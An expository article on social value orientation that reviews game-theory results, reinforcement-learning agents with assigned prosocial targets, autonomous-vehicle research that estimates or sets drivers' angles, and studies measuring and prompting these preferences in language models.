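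In repeated games, selfish players can cooperate because each can threaten to stop. Bernheim and Stark (1988), in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, argued that altruism can undermine this cooperation. Altruists are easy to exploit and may be very reluctant to punish betrayal, so they have trouble enforcing agreements. Everyone can end up worse off, including the people the altruists care about.

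Suppose two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 indefinitely, and each threatens to defect forever if the other defects once. Selfish players can sustain cooperation this way if they value the next round at least half as much as the current one. Players with a social value orientation of 14.0° need to value it only a third as much, because they are less tempted to defect. But above 14.0°, a player would rather cooperate with a defector than defect in return, so the threat is no longer credible. The players would need a different punishment, such as making the defector cooperate for a time while the victim defects.

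In *Can Altruism Hinder Cooperation?*, Nakao (2008) studied a game in which two players repeatedly give each other gifts of any size. Altruism makes cheating less tempting, but it also makes punishment milder, since altruists go on giving something after cooperation breaks down. Which effect is stronger depends on how the giver's loss grows with the size of the gift. If a gift of size a lowers the giver's payoff by a², altruism always makes cooperation easier.

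If the gift costs a⁴, cooperation can be hardest at an intermediate level of altruism. To sustain gifts at 90 per cent of the ideal size, selfish players must value the next round at least 18 per cent as much as the current one, according to Nakao's formula. The figure rises to 26 per cent if each player values the other's payoff at a ninth of their own. It falls to 6 per cent if each values it at two-thirds, because their interests then conflict little. Alger and Weibull also concluded that both altruism and their form of morality can make cooperation harder in infinitely repeated games.

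Povey (2011), in *The Socially Optimal Level of Altruism*, adds that some punishments hurt altruists less. For example, a fine deters someone less if they are glad to see the money go to others.

Punishment can matter in a game played once, too. In *Is altruism bad for cooperation?* (Hwang and Bowles, 2012), people contribute to a public good and can then pay to punish anyone who gave too little. They punish out of anger at free-riders, and altruism softens that anger. With no altruism, a person must contribute half the maximum to avoid punishment. The required amount falls as altruism rises and reaches zero when altruism is as strong as the wish to retaliate. In a middle range of altruism, people contribute just enough to avoid punishment, so more altruism means smaller contributions. Above that range, people give more than they need to because they care about the benefit to others.

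Some evidence suggests that altruists punish less. Hwang and Bowles cite a study of American students in which people one standard deviation higher in altruism spent 0.13 standard deviations less on punishing low contributors. The effect is small, and it doesn't show that groups with more altruists cooperate less.

Concern for others may matter less when people can gain later by cooperating now. Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand compared how much people gave away in a dictator game with how they played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which errors sometimes changed players' moves. People who gave more also cooperated more when cooperation could not be an equilibrium for selfish players. When it could be, giving and cooperation were not correlated.

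### Learning agents with different orientations

Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which software agents learn by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, have given SVO to their agents. In an early example, *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (2020), McKee, Gemp and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play one of two games. In HarvestPatch, agents collect apples that grow in patches, and a patch dies permanently when an agent takes its last apple. In Cleanup, apples grow only if agents leave the orchard to clean a polluted river.

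McKee and colleagues did not use the weight angle. They calculated a reward angle, the arctangent of the other agents' average reward divided by the agent's own, and gave each agent a target for it. The agent then learned to maximise:

own reward − w × |target angle − actual reward angle|

An agent with a target of 45° is therefore penalized when rewards are unequal, as well as rewarded for the apples it gets. The penalty is the same whether everyone gets one apple or a hundred. An agent with a target of 90° avoids the penalty only when the others get everything and it gets nothing.

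In 12 populations for each game, all agents had the same target, which was 0°, 45° or 90°. In another 80 for each game, targets varied around an average between 15° and 75°, with a standard deviation of about 6° to 11°. The table shows the average total reward and an equality score, which is 0 if one agent gets everything and 1 if all get the same.

| Targets | HarvestPatch reward | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup reward | Cleanup equality |
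|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Varied, average 15° | 553 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Varied, average 30° | 659 | 0.94 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Varied, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Varied, average 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Varied, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The populations of pure altruists earned a lot in total but divided it very unequally. Agents can't all give everything away, so most worked for others' benefit while a few collected the apples. McKee and colleagues point out that Kelley and Thibaut had seen the same problem in 1978. In many games, if one person puts the other's outcome first, the other does better by following their own interests than by putting the first person's outcome first in return.

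McKee and colleagues concluded that diversity in agents' targets helps. In HarvestPatch, the median agent earned 27.8 in varied populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Cleanup, the figures were 14.4 and 4.2. But they trained no uniform populations at 60° or 75°, where the varied ones did best, so much of this advantage could come from a higher average target rather than from variety. At 45°, the only average they tested with both kinds of population, the varied ones earned slightly more in both games, but rewards in Cleanup were close to zero for both kinds and less equal in the varied ones. Among varied populations with a high average, a wider spread of targets helped slightly in HarvestPatch and had no clear effect in Cleanup.

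The evidence that the targets changed behaviour is stronger. McKee and colleagues examined one successful population from each game, both with an average target of 75°. Agents with higher targets were more likely to leave the last apple in a patch and stayed further apart, which prevented them from exhausting the same patch. In Cleanup, those with higher targets removed more pollution and started cleaning while there were still apples to pick.

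### What later experiments found

In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) replaced the target with the usual weights, cos φ on an agent's own reward and sin φ on the average of the others'. They trained agents at −15°, 0°, 60° and 75° on several games, including a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. None of these angles is between 14.0° and 33.7°, so each agent should have one best move whatever its partner does. The agents did learn either to cooperate or to defect, regardless of the partner.

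They then trained a new, selfish agent to play against these four and tested it with unfamiliar partners. In the prisoner's dilemma, it learned to defect against everyone, because defecting is the best reply to partners who don't react. It did badly with partners who return cooperation, such as those playing tit-for-tat. In a stag hunt, it learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors.

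Training with varied partners changed an agent's behaviour much more than it improved its performance. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agent scored 0.876 in the stag hunt, compared with 0.856 for one trained against selfish partners. It scored lower than that agent in the prisoner's dilemma (0.738 against 0.777) and in a game of chicken (0.696 against 0.745). Giving the partners different outcome weights varied their habits but didn't make them respond to what others do.

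*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) proposes adding a preference for fairness to SVO weights. This might help because, as in the prisoner's dilemma above, weights alone can leave one player with 5 and the other with nothing.

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) examines how much concern for others learning agents need in order to cooperate. Each agent keeps a share of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. The self-interest level is the largest share that agents can keep while still preferring to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it is 60 per cent, which corresponds to a social value orientation angle of 33.7°.

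No formula gives the answer for games with many steps, so Willis and colleagues estimated it by training agents. They started with agents that had learned to play selfishly, then gradually lowered the share of its own reward each agent kept until the group's total reward stopped improving. They repeated this five times for each game. The table shows the average total reward for seven agents in Commons Harvest and Clean Up, which resemble the two games McKee and colleagues used.

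| Share kept | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |

They put the self-interest level at 0.29 to 0.33 for Commons Harvest and 0.25 to 0.29 for Clean Up. The Clean Up estimate depends on their statistical cutoff. They treated a result as worse than the best one if the p-value was below 0.1, and the p-value for a share of 0.29 was 0.06. With the more common cutoff of 0.05, the Clean Up estimate would also have been 0.29 to 0.33.

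An agent that keeps 29 per cent of its reward values an apple for any one of the six others 0.4 times as much as an apple for itself. Its weight angle is about 22° when measured towards each of them individually, but about 67° when measured towards their average. A group of agents at 45° towards the average of the others may therefore still care too little to cooperate.

When Willis and colleagues trained new agents without the gradual steps, those at the self-interest level, which shared only as much as necessary, did better than those that shared everything equally. The researchers suggest that an agent learns more easily when its reward depends more on its own actions.

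A third game, Externality Mushrooms, turned out not to be a social dilemma. Agents can eat red mushrooms, which reward only the eater, or green ones, which reward everyone. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so even a selfish agent does better in the long run by eating green ones. Agents that started with a full group failed to discover this and ate mostly red mushrooms. Their low rewards came from poor learning, so making them care more about each other would have been the wrong remedy.

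In Commons Harvest, sharing rewards ended the overharvesting, but the agents did not learn to work together well. Seven agents that shared all rewards equally collected fewer apples in total than one agent playing alone, so they would all have earned more if six of them had done nothing.

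## Estimating and setting social value orientation in autonomous driving

Some researchers in autonomous driving estimate an SVO angle for each human driver near an autonomous vehicle, to predict who will make room for it. Others give the vehicle its own angle, which sets how much it will slow down or give way for other people's benefit. Estimated angles improve predictions, but they can swing from selfish to prosocial within seconds, so they reflect a driver's current behavior more than the lasting preference that psychologists measure.

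### How a vehicle estimates a driver's angle

Merging and turning across oncoming traffic are hard for autonomous vehicles because both often depend on another driver making room. A vehicle that waits for a clear road may never get one in heavy traffic, and its caution can surprise the people behind it. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, cite an analysis of crashes involving autonomous vehicles in California. In 57 per cent of those crashes, a human driver hit the autonomous vehicle from behind. Schwarting and colleagues propose that the vehicle should estimate how much each nearby driver cares about others, and plan accordingly.

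In Schwarting and colleagues' method, a driver gets a reward at every moment that depends on things such as delay, comfort, distance from other cars and progress towards a goal. They learned these rewards from NGSIM, a public set of vehicle paths from US highways, using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people value from what they do. The technique assumes that the probability of a driver taking a path is proportional to the exponential of the path's utility, so drivers usually choose good paths but sometimes choose slightly worse ones. It then finds the rewards that make the real paths most likely.

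A driver's utility is cos φ times their own reward plus sin φ times the other driver's, added up over a short period ahead. Since each driver's best path depends on what the others do, the vehicle looks for a Nash equilibrium among everyone's plans. Schwarting and colleagues write down the conditions that every driver's best plan must satisfy, including the safety constraints, and solve them all at once. The alternative, letting each driver in the model respond to the others in turn until nobody wants to change, can take too many rounds. Solving the conditions together finds a local equilibrium. When there are two equilibria, as when either driver could go first at a junction, the one it finds may depend on where the search starts.

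To estimate a driver's angle, the vehicle predicts the driver's path for a range of candidate angles and checks which prediction comes closest to the real path. A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose a car wants to merge in front of a driver, who can brake at b metres per second squared. Braking costs the driver b² and benefits the merging car by 2b. The driver's utility is then:

utility = −cos φ × b² + sin φ × 2b

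This is largest when b equals tan φ. A selfish driver doesn't brake, a driver at 27° brakes at about 0.5, and a driver at 45° brakes at 1. If the vehicle detects the driver braking at 0.5, the best estimate is 27°. The real method compares whole paths. A candidate angle's likelihood falls along a bell curve as the distance between the path it predicts and the actual path grows.

As it drives, the vehicle repeatedly observes the other cars, updates its estimates of their drivers' angles, chooses its own angle, solves the game and carries out its part of the solution. The user can set the vehicle's angle, or it can change with the situation.

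Schwarting and colleagues define socially compliant driving as driving that other people can predict. They suggest that a vehicle could become more competitive while merging, as human drivers seem to, and that a prosocial angle may suit a cooperative vehicle. Predictability and prosociality can conflict, because the most predictable way to drive is not always the most considerate.

### The test on 92 merges

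Schwarting and colleagues tested their predictions on 92 merges into congested traffic on US Highway 101. In the baseline method, each driver plans a path while treating other cars as moving obstacles that stay in their lanes. The other three methods solve the game with different assumptions about drivers' angles. The table shows the mean squared error in predicted position, relative to the baseline.

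| Prediction method | Relative error | Reduction from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| No interaction between drivers | 1.0 | |
| Game in which everyone is selfish | 0.947 | 5% |
| Game with the best fixed angle | 0.821 | 18% |
| Game with an angle updated online | 0.753 | 25% |

The paper's headline figure of 25 per cent compares the last row with the first. Part of this gain comes from modelling how drivers respond to each other, which the selfish game also does. Updating the angle reduces the error by about 20 per cent compared with the selfish game. Both percentages are reductions in squared error, which look larger than the same gains measured in metres. The root mean squared error, a typical distance between predicted and actual positions, falls by about 13 per cent from the baseline and 11 per cent from the selfish game.

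The best fixed angle could differ between merges, so a vehicle that assumed the same angle for everyone would not achieve an error of 0.821.

It is less clear what the angle measures. The last two methods have one number that the vehicle can adjust to fit a particular driver, while the selfish game has none. Adjusting a different number, such as the distance a driver likes to keep from the car in front, might have reduced the error as well. Without that comparison, the test shows that tracking differences between drivers helps, but not that those differences are in how much they care about others.

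Schwarting and colleagues also ran simulations in which they knew the drivers' true angles. In one, an autonomous vehicle had to merge near a simulated driver with an angle of 80°. The estimate was inaccurate and very uncertain while the cars had little effect on each other. It quickly approached 80° as the vehicle neared the end of its lane and the two had to respond to each other, then drifted away again after the merge. In another simulation, the vehicle waited for two selfish oncoming drivers, then turned left in front of an altruistic third driver who slowed down. These simulated drivers followed the same kind of model that the vehicle used to predict them, so the results show that the method can recover an angle when its assumptions are correct, which is easier than estimating a real driver's angle.

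### Angles that change within seconds

In the merge that Schwarting and colleagues describe in most detail, both drivers look selfish after two seconds, and the driver already on the highway leaves too small a gap for the other. By five seconds, the highway driver has dropped back and looks prosocial. After the other car merges, the highway driver closes the gap and looks selfish again. By comparison, people's slider scores correlated at 0.58 over four years.

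Some of this movement may come from poor estimates. It is hard to infer a driver's orientation from their path when no other driver needs anything from them, as the simulation with the 80° driver showed. But poor estimates are unlikely to explain all of the movement, because allowing the angle to change during a merge improved the predictions. Allowing this change accounts for about a third of the total improvement over the selfish game, from 0.947 to 0.753.

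Zhou, Peng and Ma (2025), in *SocialTraj*, report even larger swings. Their system estimates a driver's angle from three seconds of movement, then uses it to help generate possible paths for the next five seconds. In one merge from the NGSIM data, both drivers start near 0°. The driver in the target lane stays slow to let the other car in, and their angle rises towards 135°. After the merge it falls towards 22.5°, while the merging driver's angle rises towards 135°, even though that driver is speeding up.

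At 135°, the weight on a driver's own reward is about −0.71. Taken literally, this means the driver wants to be worse off and would accept a delay even if it helped nobody. That's an unlikely description of someone accelerating into an open road. Zhou and colleagues explain that the estimate captures the mutual benefit of the driver's higher speed, but that benefit is an outcome, which a purely selfish driver could also have produced.

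The definitions in *SocialTraj* add to the problem. One equation calculates the angle from the ratio between the driver's and the group's expected rewards, which measures how well each does rather than how much the driver cares about the group's outcome. The "group" reward also includes safe following distances and considerate lane changes, so a driver who keeps a long gap for their own safety would look more prosocial. The text gives a starting range of 0° to 90°, which would rule out 135°, but the algorithm allows a full circle.

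Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers looked more competitive than other drivers (p < 0.002). Merging drivers are unlikely to be more competitive people, since everyone who joins a highway from a ramp has to merge. Their situation is different because their lane is about to end.

### How errors in the rewards can look like orientation

The accuracy of an estimated angle depends on the rewards the model assumes. If the model is wrong about what a driver wants for themselves, the estimated angle shifts to fit the driver's behaviour. In the braking example, the model assumes that braking reduces every driver's own reward by b², so it always estimates an angle whose tangent is b. The table shows what it would estimate for four drivers.

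| Driver | True angle | Braking | Estimated angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the costs the model assumes | 27° | 0.5 | 27° |
| Minds braking half as much | 27° | 1.0 | 45° |
| Also wants more space for safety | 0° | 0.5 | 27° |
| Also needs to hurry | 0° | −0.5 | −27° |

For the third driver, each unit of braking brings an extra unit of safety, so a completely selfish person brakes at 0.5 and looks fairly prosocial. The fourth driver is running out of road, so each unit of braking takes away an extra unit. They speed up, and the model's estimate implies that they would give up some of their own reward to hold the other driver back. If the rewards that Schwarting and colleagues learned understate how urgent a merge is, this would explain why merging drivers looked competitive.

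Errors about the other person's reward have a similar effect. If braking helps the merging car twice as much as the model assumes, a driver at 27° will brake at 1.0 and the model will again estimate 45°.

A driver's behaviour also depends on what they expect other drivers to do. Even a selfish driver will brake for a car they expect to cut in, because a collision would be worse. The model infers each driver's expectations from the equilibrium. If a driver expects something else, perhaps because the other car is drifting towards the line, the model will classify their caution as generosity. Decomposed games avoid this problem because the other person has no move.

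In *SocialDriveGen*, Tian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) raise two further objections to representing a driver by one angle. The first is that it doesn't distinguish recklessness from selfishness. A selfish driver cares a lot about their own safety and comfort but little about anyone else's, while a reckless driver cares little about either. The angle depends only on the ratio between the two concerns, so if both drivers ignore other people completely, both are at 0°.

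Their second objection is that drivers can't care about goals they can't see. A driver can guess that the person in the next lane wants to avoid a crash, but not that they need the next exit. Tian and colleagues therefore apply the angle only to what they call intrinsic rewards, such as safety, comfort and keeping to a lane, and keep each driver's task separate:

reward = λ × (cos φ × own intrinsic + sin φ × other's intrinsic) + own task reward

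The number λ sets how much safety and comfort matter compared with the task, so a reckless driver has a low λ. Tian and colleagues use this formula to generate simulated traffic for testing autonomous vehicles. The table shows how often the simulated cars came within four seconds of a collision and how well the drivers performed their tasks.

| λ | φ | Close encounters | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
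| 1.0 | −45° | 72.7% | 0.31 |
| 1.0 | 0° | 67.3% | 0.37 |
| 1.0 | 45° | 63.6% | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0° | 65.5% | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0° | 69.1% | 0.69 |

Reducing λ from 1.0 to 0.3 nearly doubled the task reward at the same angle, which supports using a second number alongside the angle. The evidence that the angle controls aggressiveness is weaker. All the percentages are multiples of 1/55, which suggests that the researchers ran 55 scenarios. If so, competitive drivers had 40 close encounters and prosocial drivers had 35, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

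### Speeding among drivers who took the Slider Measure

To test directly whether fitted angles measure SVO, researchers would give drivers the Slider Measure, estimate their angles from how they drive, and compare the two. None of these studies did this. The nearest evidence comes from *Social values behind the wheel* (Kalantari, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2026), which measured SVO properly but asked people about their driving instead of observing it.

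Researchers surveyed 361 drivers in the West Midlands of England, 468 in Athens and 118 in Valencia. Each driver completed the Slider Measure and answered questions about their driving habits. They also saw pictures of local roads and rated how likely they would be to break the speed limit in 24 to 32 situations, which varied in traffic, road layout, speed limit and whether there was a speed camera. Average Slider scores were between 28° and 30° in all three places.

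SVO could plausibly affect speeding, because the driver saves time while other people bear some of the danger. Kalantari and colleagues used SVO only as a moderator, a factor that changes how strongly other things are related to speeding, so their analysis doesn't show whether prosocial drivers speed less overall.

The clearest results from the West Midlands and Athens point in opposite directions. People who said they usually ignore speed limits were more likely to say they would speed in the pictured situations, and the strength of this link was about 0.60 on the model's scale in both places. A higher Slider score weakened the link by 0.495 in the West Midlands but strengthened it by 0.152 in Athens. If the researchers standardised the scores, as the size of these figures suggests, the link for someone one standard deviation above the average score would be about 0.10 in the West Midlands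 and about 0.75 in Athens.

SVO also raised the effect of driving experience in the West Midlands and lowered it in the other two places. The researchers tested 46 moderating effects of SVO and found 15 to be statistically significant, compared with the two or three that chance alone would produce. SVO is therefore probably related to how people answered, but not in a way that would let a vehicle infer a driver's SVO from their speed.

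Kalantari and colleagues suggest that prosocial drivers in Athens may try to keep up with the traffic around them where people tolerate minor speeding. That would make sense if matching other drivers' speed seems considerate, but the study didn't measure what drivers thought others expected of them. Social pressure to give acceptable answers may also have affected the results, and the Valencia sample was small.

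Another finding suggests that drivers who are considerate in one way are not always considerate in others. In the West Midlands and Athens, people who said they help others overtake and let pedestrians cross were more likely to say they would speed. This may be because some of them chose high numbers throughout the questionnaire. But if the pattern is real, an angle estimated from how someone treats a merging car may not predict whether they speed.

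### Predicting without measuring a trait

An estimated angle can still be useful. A vehicle that needs to merge in the next few seconds only has to determine whether the driver beside it is making room, not whether that driver is a generous person. An angle can summarise the driver's behaviour in one number even if it misrepresents the motive.

Zhou and colleagues provide some support for this argument. They removed parts of their system or held them fixed, then measured the average distance, in metres, between predicted and actual positions. HighD, the second dataset in the table, comes from German highways.

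| Information the system used | NGSIM | HighD |
|---|---|---|
| No angle and no plan for the autonomous vehicle | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Everyone at 0°, with the plan | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Everyone at 45°, with the plan | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Everyone at 90°, with the plan | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Updated angle, without the plan | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Updated angle, with the plan | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Compared with assuming 45° for everyone, updating the angle reduced the error modestly, by 3 centimetres on NGSIM and 4 on HighD. Knowing the autonomous vehicle's own plan reduced the error by about the same amount or slightly more.

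The system can benefit from an estimated angle of 135° because it learns what tends to happen next when the estimate has that value. The system would work equally well if the researchers gave the number another name, as long as they calculated it consistently.

This defence limits how engineers should use the angle. A vehicle shouldn't assume that a driver who just made room will do so again, or carry an estimate over from one encounter to the next. It also can't rely on surveys of SVO for its initial estimate. Schwarting and colleagues argue that a model with SVO should be more accurate than one that treats drivers as purely selfish, because about half of people are prosocial and about 40 per cent individualistic. Those shares come from people dividing money or points, so they would help a vehicle predict how the drivers around it will behave only if dividing money and making room depended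 on the same preference.

### Choosing the vehicle's own angle

The question of whether social value orientation is a trait doesn't arise when its angle is a setting in a vehicle's reward. In *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (2021), Toghi and colleagues argue that human drivers vary too much for engineers to rely on their goodwill, so autonomous vehicles should take responsibility for improving traffic. In their main example, a vehicle must merge into a line of human drivers and autonomous vehicles, and the autonomous ones can open a gap. The aim is for everyone to travel as far as possible without collisions.

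Many of these systems use reinforcement learning. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) notes that this has a practical advantage over the method of Schwarting and colleagues, because the vehicle does most of its computing during training and doesn't have to solve for an equilibrium while it drives.

Engineers first have to decide which other road users' rewards count. *Interaction-aware Decision-making* uses a pedestrian's reward. *Socially Compliant Control of Autonomous Vehicles with Application to Eco-Driving* (2024) uses only the reward of the driver behind. *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2022) uses the overall reward of the other vehicles. If the driver behind is the only other party that counts, the vehicle gets no reward for letting in a car from a side road, whatever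 the vehicle's SVO angle, and may even be penalized for it.

Designers also choose the range of angles. *RACE-SM* (2024), which trains a vehicle to join a highway from a ramp, uses only angles from 0° to 90°. The pedestrian study uses the same range because its designers want the vehicle to give way when necessary. This range rules out the competitive merging that Schwarting and colleagues thought might make a vehicle more predictable.

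*Robustness and Adaptability* reports that the best angle for traffic as a whole is somewhere between 0° and 90°. A vehicle at 0° gets no reward for helping others by opening a gap, while at 90° its own progress doesn't count. The ideal angle also depends on how the designers measure rewards, including whether they add up or average the others' rewards, a choice that also matters in public goods games.

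### One prosocial vehicle in a queue

In *Learn2Drive*, Liu, Halder and colleagues (2025) show how much the definition of self-interest matters. They simulated a line of five vehicles in stop-and-go traffic. The first followed the speeds of a real car from an experiment in Arizona, the second was the autonomous vehicle, and the last three followed a standard model of human driving. The self-interested part of the autonomous vehicle's objective penalized its squared acceleration, a rough measure of energy use. The part representing others' interests penalized the squared difference between a follower's speed and that follower's desired speed.

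These two costs have different units, so an angle of 45° has no definite meaning until the designers put them on a common scale. Liu and colleagues divided each cost by its average size in the training data. Different training data would change these averages and therefore the trade-off that 45° represents.

The table shows the results at three angles. The speeds are changes from 0°.

| Angle | Vehicle's energy measure | Vehicle's speed | First follower | Second follower | Third follower |
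|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.02 | | | | |
| 45° | 0.45 | +68% | +51% | +43% | +35% |
| 90° | 0.55 | +72% | +55% | +47% | +38% |

Most of the improvement came between 0° and 45°. Raising the angle from 45° to 90° increased the energy measure by about another fifth but speeds by only a few percentage points. Simulations with eight and ten vehicles followed the same pattern.

The large gains reflect the choice of baseline more than the benefits of concern for others. At 0°, the vehicle is set to avoid acceleration but not to make progress, so it drives at 1 to 2 metres per second and lets the gap ahead grow to 53 metres. An ordinary selfish driver would want to close that gap, which would also help the cars behind. The vehicle's own speed rises by 68 per cent when it becomes prosocial, so its selfish setting is a poor model of a passenger's self-interest. A fairer comparison would use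 a selfish vehicle that also aims to make progress.

During training, Liu and colleagues also added a penalty for cases where the vehicle's own cost did not rise with the angle or the followers' cost did not fall. This penalty partly built in the expected direction of the trend, but not its size.

Liu and colleagues set the angle by hand because it is hard to learn from records of human driving, which don't label anyone as egoistic or altruistic. They also cite research showing that attackers can exploit prosocial vehicles. For instance, a driver who knows that a vehicle will always make room has a reason to cut in.

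### When selfish drivers absorb the benefit

Human drivers can unintentionally cancel out the benefit of an autonomous vehicle's altruistic driving. Wang, He and Li (2026), in *When Altruism Meets Autonomy*, studied a stretch of highway where cars join and leave within a short distance. Drivers staying on the highway can keep to the outer lane, alongside the joining and leaving cars, or move to the inner lane to avoid them. Total delay would be lower if more of these drivers stayed in the outer lane, but selfish drivers move over until neither lane is quicker.

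In the study's main example, about 60 of every 100 such drivers stay when everyone is selfish, while total delay would be lowest if about 70 did. Suppose 30 of the 100 cars are altruistic autonomous vehicles, and all 30 stay. The outer lane would become slower if the same number of human drivers stayed, so some of them move over until only 30 remain, which leaves the total at 60 and total delay unchanged.

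This continues until 60 per cent of the cars are autonomous and no human drivers are left in the outer lane. Above that share, each additional altruistic vehicle adds to the number that stay, and total delay falls until the share reaches about 70 per cent. In this range the altruistic vehicles are delayed more and more, while human drivers benefit from the quicker lane. Total delay never rises, which fits Brown's result that altruists do no harm on parallel roads open to everyone.

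Wang and colleagues then gave vehicles different angles. These angles differ from those in the usual formula because they weight a vehicle's own delay against the delay it adds to the whole system, including its own. A vehicle at 90° therefore gives its own delay the same weight as everyone else's, which is 45° in the usual formula. At 45°, it gives its own delay twice as much weight, which is about 27° in the usual formula. This explains why vehicles below 90° reduced total delay but didn't reach the lowest possible level, even when most cars were autonomous.

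In another example, all the autonomous vehicles had the same angle and all the human drivers were selfish. Delay began to fall when about 65 per cent of cars were autonomous. With a mixture of angles in both groups, delay didn't begin to fall until about 75 per cent were autonomous. Because both groups changed at once, the comparison can't show which one caused the difference.

These thresholds come from a mathematical model of one kind of junction and would differ on other roads, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the exact numbers. A vehicle's angle determines what it gives up, and who benefits depends on the people around it.

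## Measuring and prompting social value orientation in language models

Researchers either measure a large language model's social value orientation with a test such as the Slider Measure or induce an orientation by describing it in the prompt. Induced orientations usually shift a model's choices in games in the expected direction. Test scores change with the wording of the question and have predicted these choices poorly.

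### Giving a model the Slider Measure

The Slider Measure is easy to turn into text because each item is a list of nine payoff pairs. In their October 2026 study of language models, Saponara and colleagues numbered the pairs, explained that the first amount went to the model and the second to another participant, and asked the model to reply with a single digit.

The simplest way to score a model is to give it the test several times, since its answers may vary, and apply the usual formula to each set of six answers. Saponara's team instead used the probabilities behind the answers. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The researchers rescaled the probabilities of the digits 1 to 9 to add up to 1. They then calculated the probability and Slider score of each of the 531,441 possible sets of six answers,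 which gave a distribution of scores for each model.

This calculation treats the six answers as independent, which can produce scores that don't match any of the types a model is imitating. Suppose a model is equally likely to answer as an individualist who scores 7.82° or as a prosocial who scores 37.09°. These two people differ only on items 4 and 6. The calculation treats each item as a separate coin toss, so half of the results combine one person's answer to item 4 with the other's answer to item 6, giving scores of about 16° and 29°. A wide distribution is therefore weak evidence that a model reproduces the variety found among people.

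### An early test with assigned orientations

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Value Alignment Evaluation for Large Language Models*, gave the Slider Measure to eight models, including GPT-4, ChatGPT and Claude. They wanted to know how well a model could adopt an orientation, not which one it had to begin with. They asked each model to describe a person with altruistic, prosocial, individualistic or "hyper-competitive" values and then to pretend to be that person. In one version, the model also wrote itself a goal before answering. They ran ten trials of each test and marked the results with this formula:

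mark = 60 − |Slider score − target score|

The target angles were 57.15° for altruists, 45° for prosocials, 0° for individualists and −12.04° for competitors. GPT-4 came closest to the targets overall, followed by Claude, and nearly all the models did well when prompted to be prosocial. Zhang and colleagues suggest that safety training may make models reluctant to express values that seem harmful, such as competitiveness.

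The marking scheme could explain part of this pattern. A model that ignored its instructions and chose the middle of every line would score 22.9°. It would get about 38 out of 60 as a prosocial and 37 as an individualist, but only 26 as an altruist and 25 as a competitor. The targets for altruists and competitors are also category boundaries rather than ideal scores, so a perfect altruist gets only 55.8.

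A more basic problem is that a model can confuse the two payoffs, as an example in the paper shows. On item 1, the chooser receives 85 points whatever they pick, so an altruist should choose (85, 85). A model playing an altruist chose (85, 50) and explained that this gave 85 to the other person and 50 to itself. If it had answered the other five items as a perfect altruist, this mistake would have lowered its Slider score from 61.39° to 57.03°, which counts as prosocial rather than altruistic, but raised its mark from 55.8 to 59.9.

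### What models choose without an assigned orientation

*Large Language Model Psychometrics*, a 2025 review of psychological tests for language models, reports that SVO tests mostly find prosocial tendencies. It appears to base this on work by Zhang's team, which would be weak support because those models were playing assigned roles.

Dictator games provide more direct evidence. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) found that GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models gave away more than people did. But *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025), another dictator game study, reports that slight changes to a prompt can significantly affect models' decisions.

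Saponara and colleagues tested two such changes on the Slider Measure. One version of the prompt described the model as a participant choosing what it preferred, and the other as an expert predicting what a participant would prefer. Models scored higher on average when predicting. GPT-5.4 changed most, from self-interested to prosocial when the options were in their standard order. A model that predicts a prosocial choice may simply have learned that most people are prosocial, so the two versions don't measure the same thing.

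The researchers also reversed the order of the nine options. The payoffs were the same, so the scores should have been too, but on average they fell. Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5.4 Nano scored lower and GPT-5.4 scored higher, so no single correction for order would work for every model.

### Whether elicited preferences predict play

The same study found no relationship between models' elicited scores and their play in the two centipede games that people had played earlier, one ending with nothing for either player and the other with an equal split. This is weak evidence on its own, because with only eight models a correlation has to be above about 0.7 to be statistically significant. In people, the correlation between SVO and cooperation is only about 0.3, and the study could easily have missed a link of that size.

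*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) provides stronger evidence. The researchers gave three models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B) 15 preference tests that included allocation choices like those in the Slider Measure. The models also played three social dilemmas: a public goods game, a game in which low contributions risked a loss for both players, and a game in which both players drew on a shared resource. The researchers estimated how much weight each model gave to its partner's payoff, allowing for short-sighted planning and random errors.

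In the preference tests, all three models weighted their partner's payoff about as much as their own, which corresponds to a weight angle near 45°. But in all three games, the weight they gave it was close to zero. The researchers then used the test results to predict choices in the final round, when players had no future rounds to plan for. In every game, every model earned more for itself than predicted.

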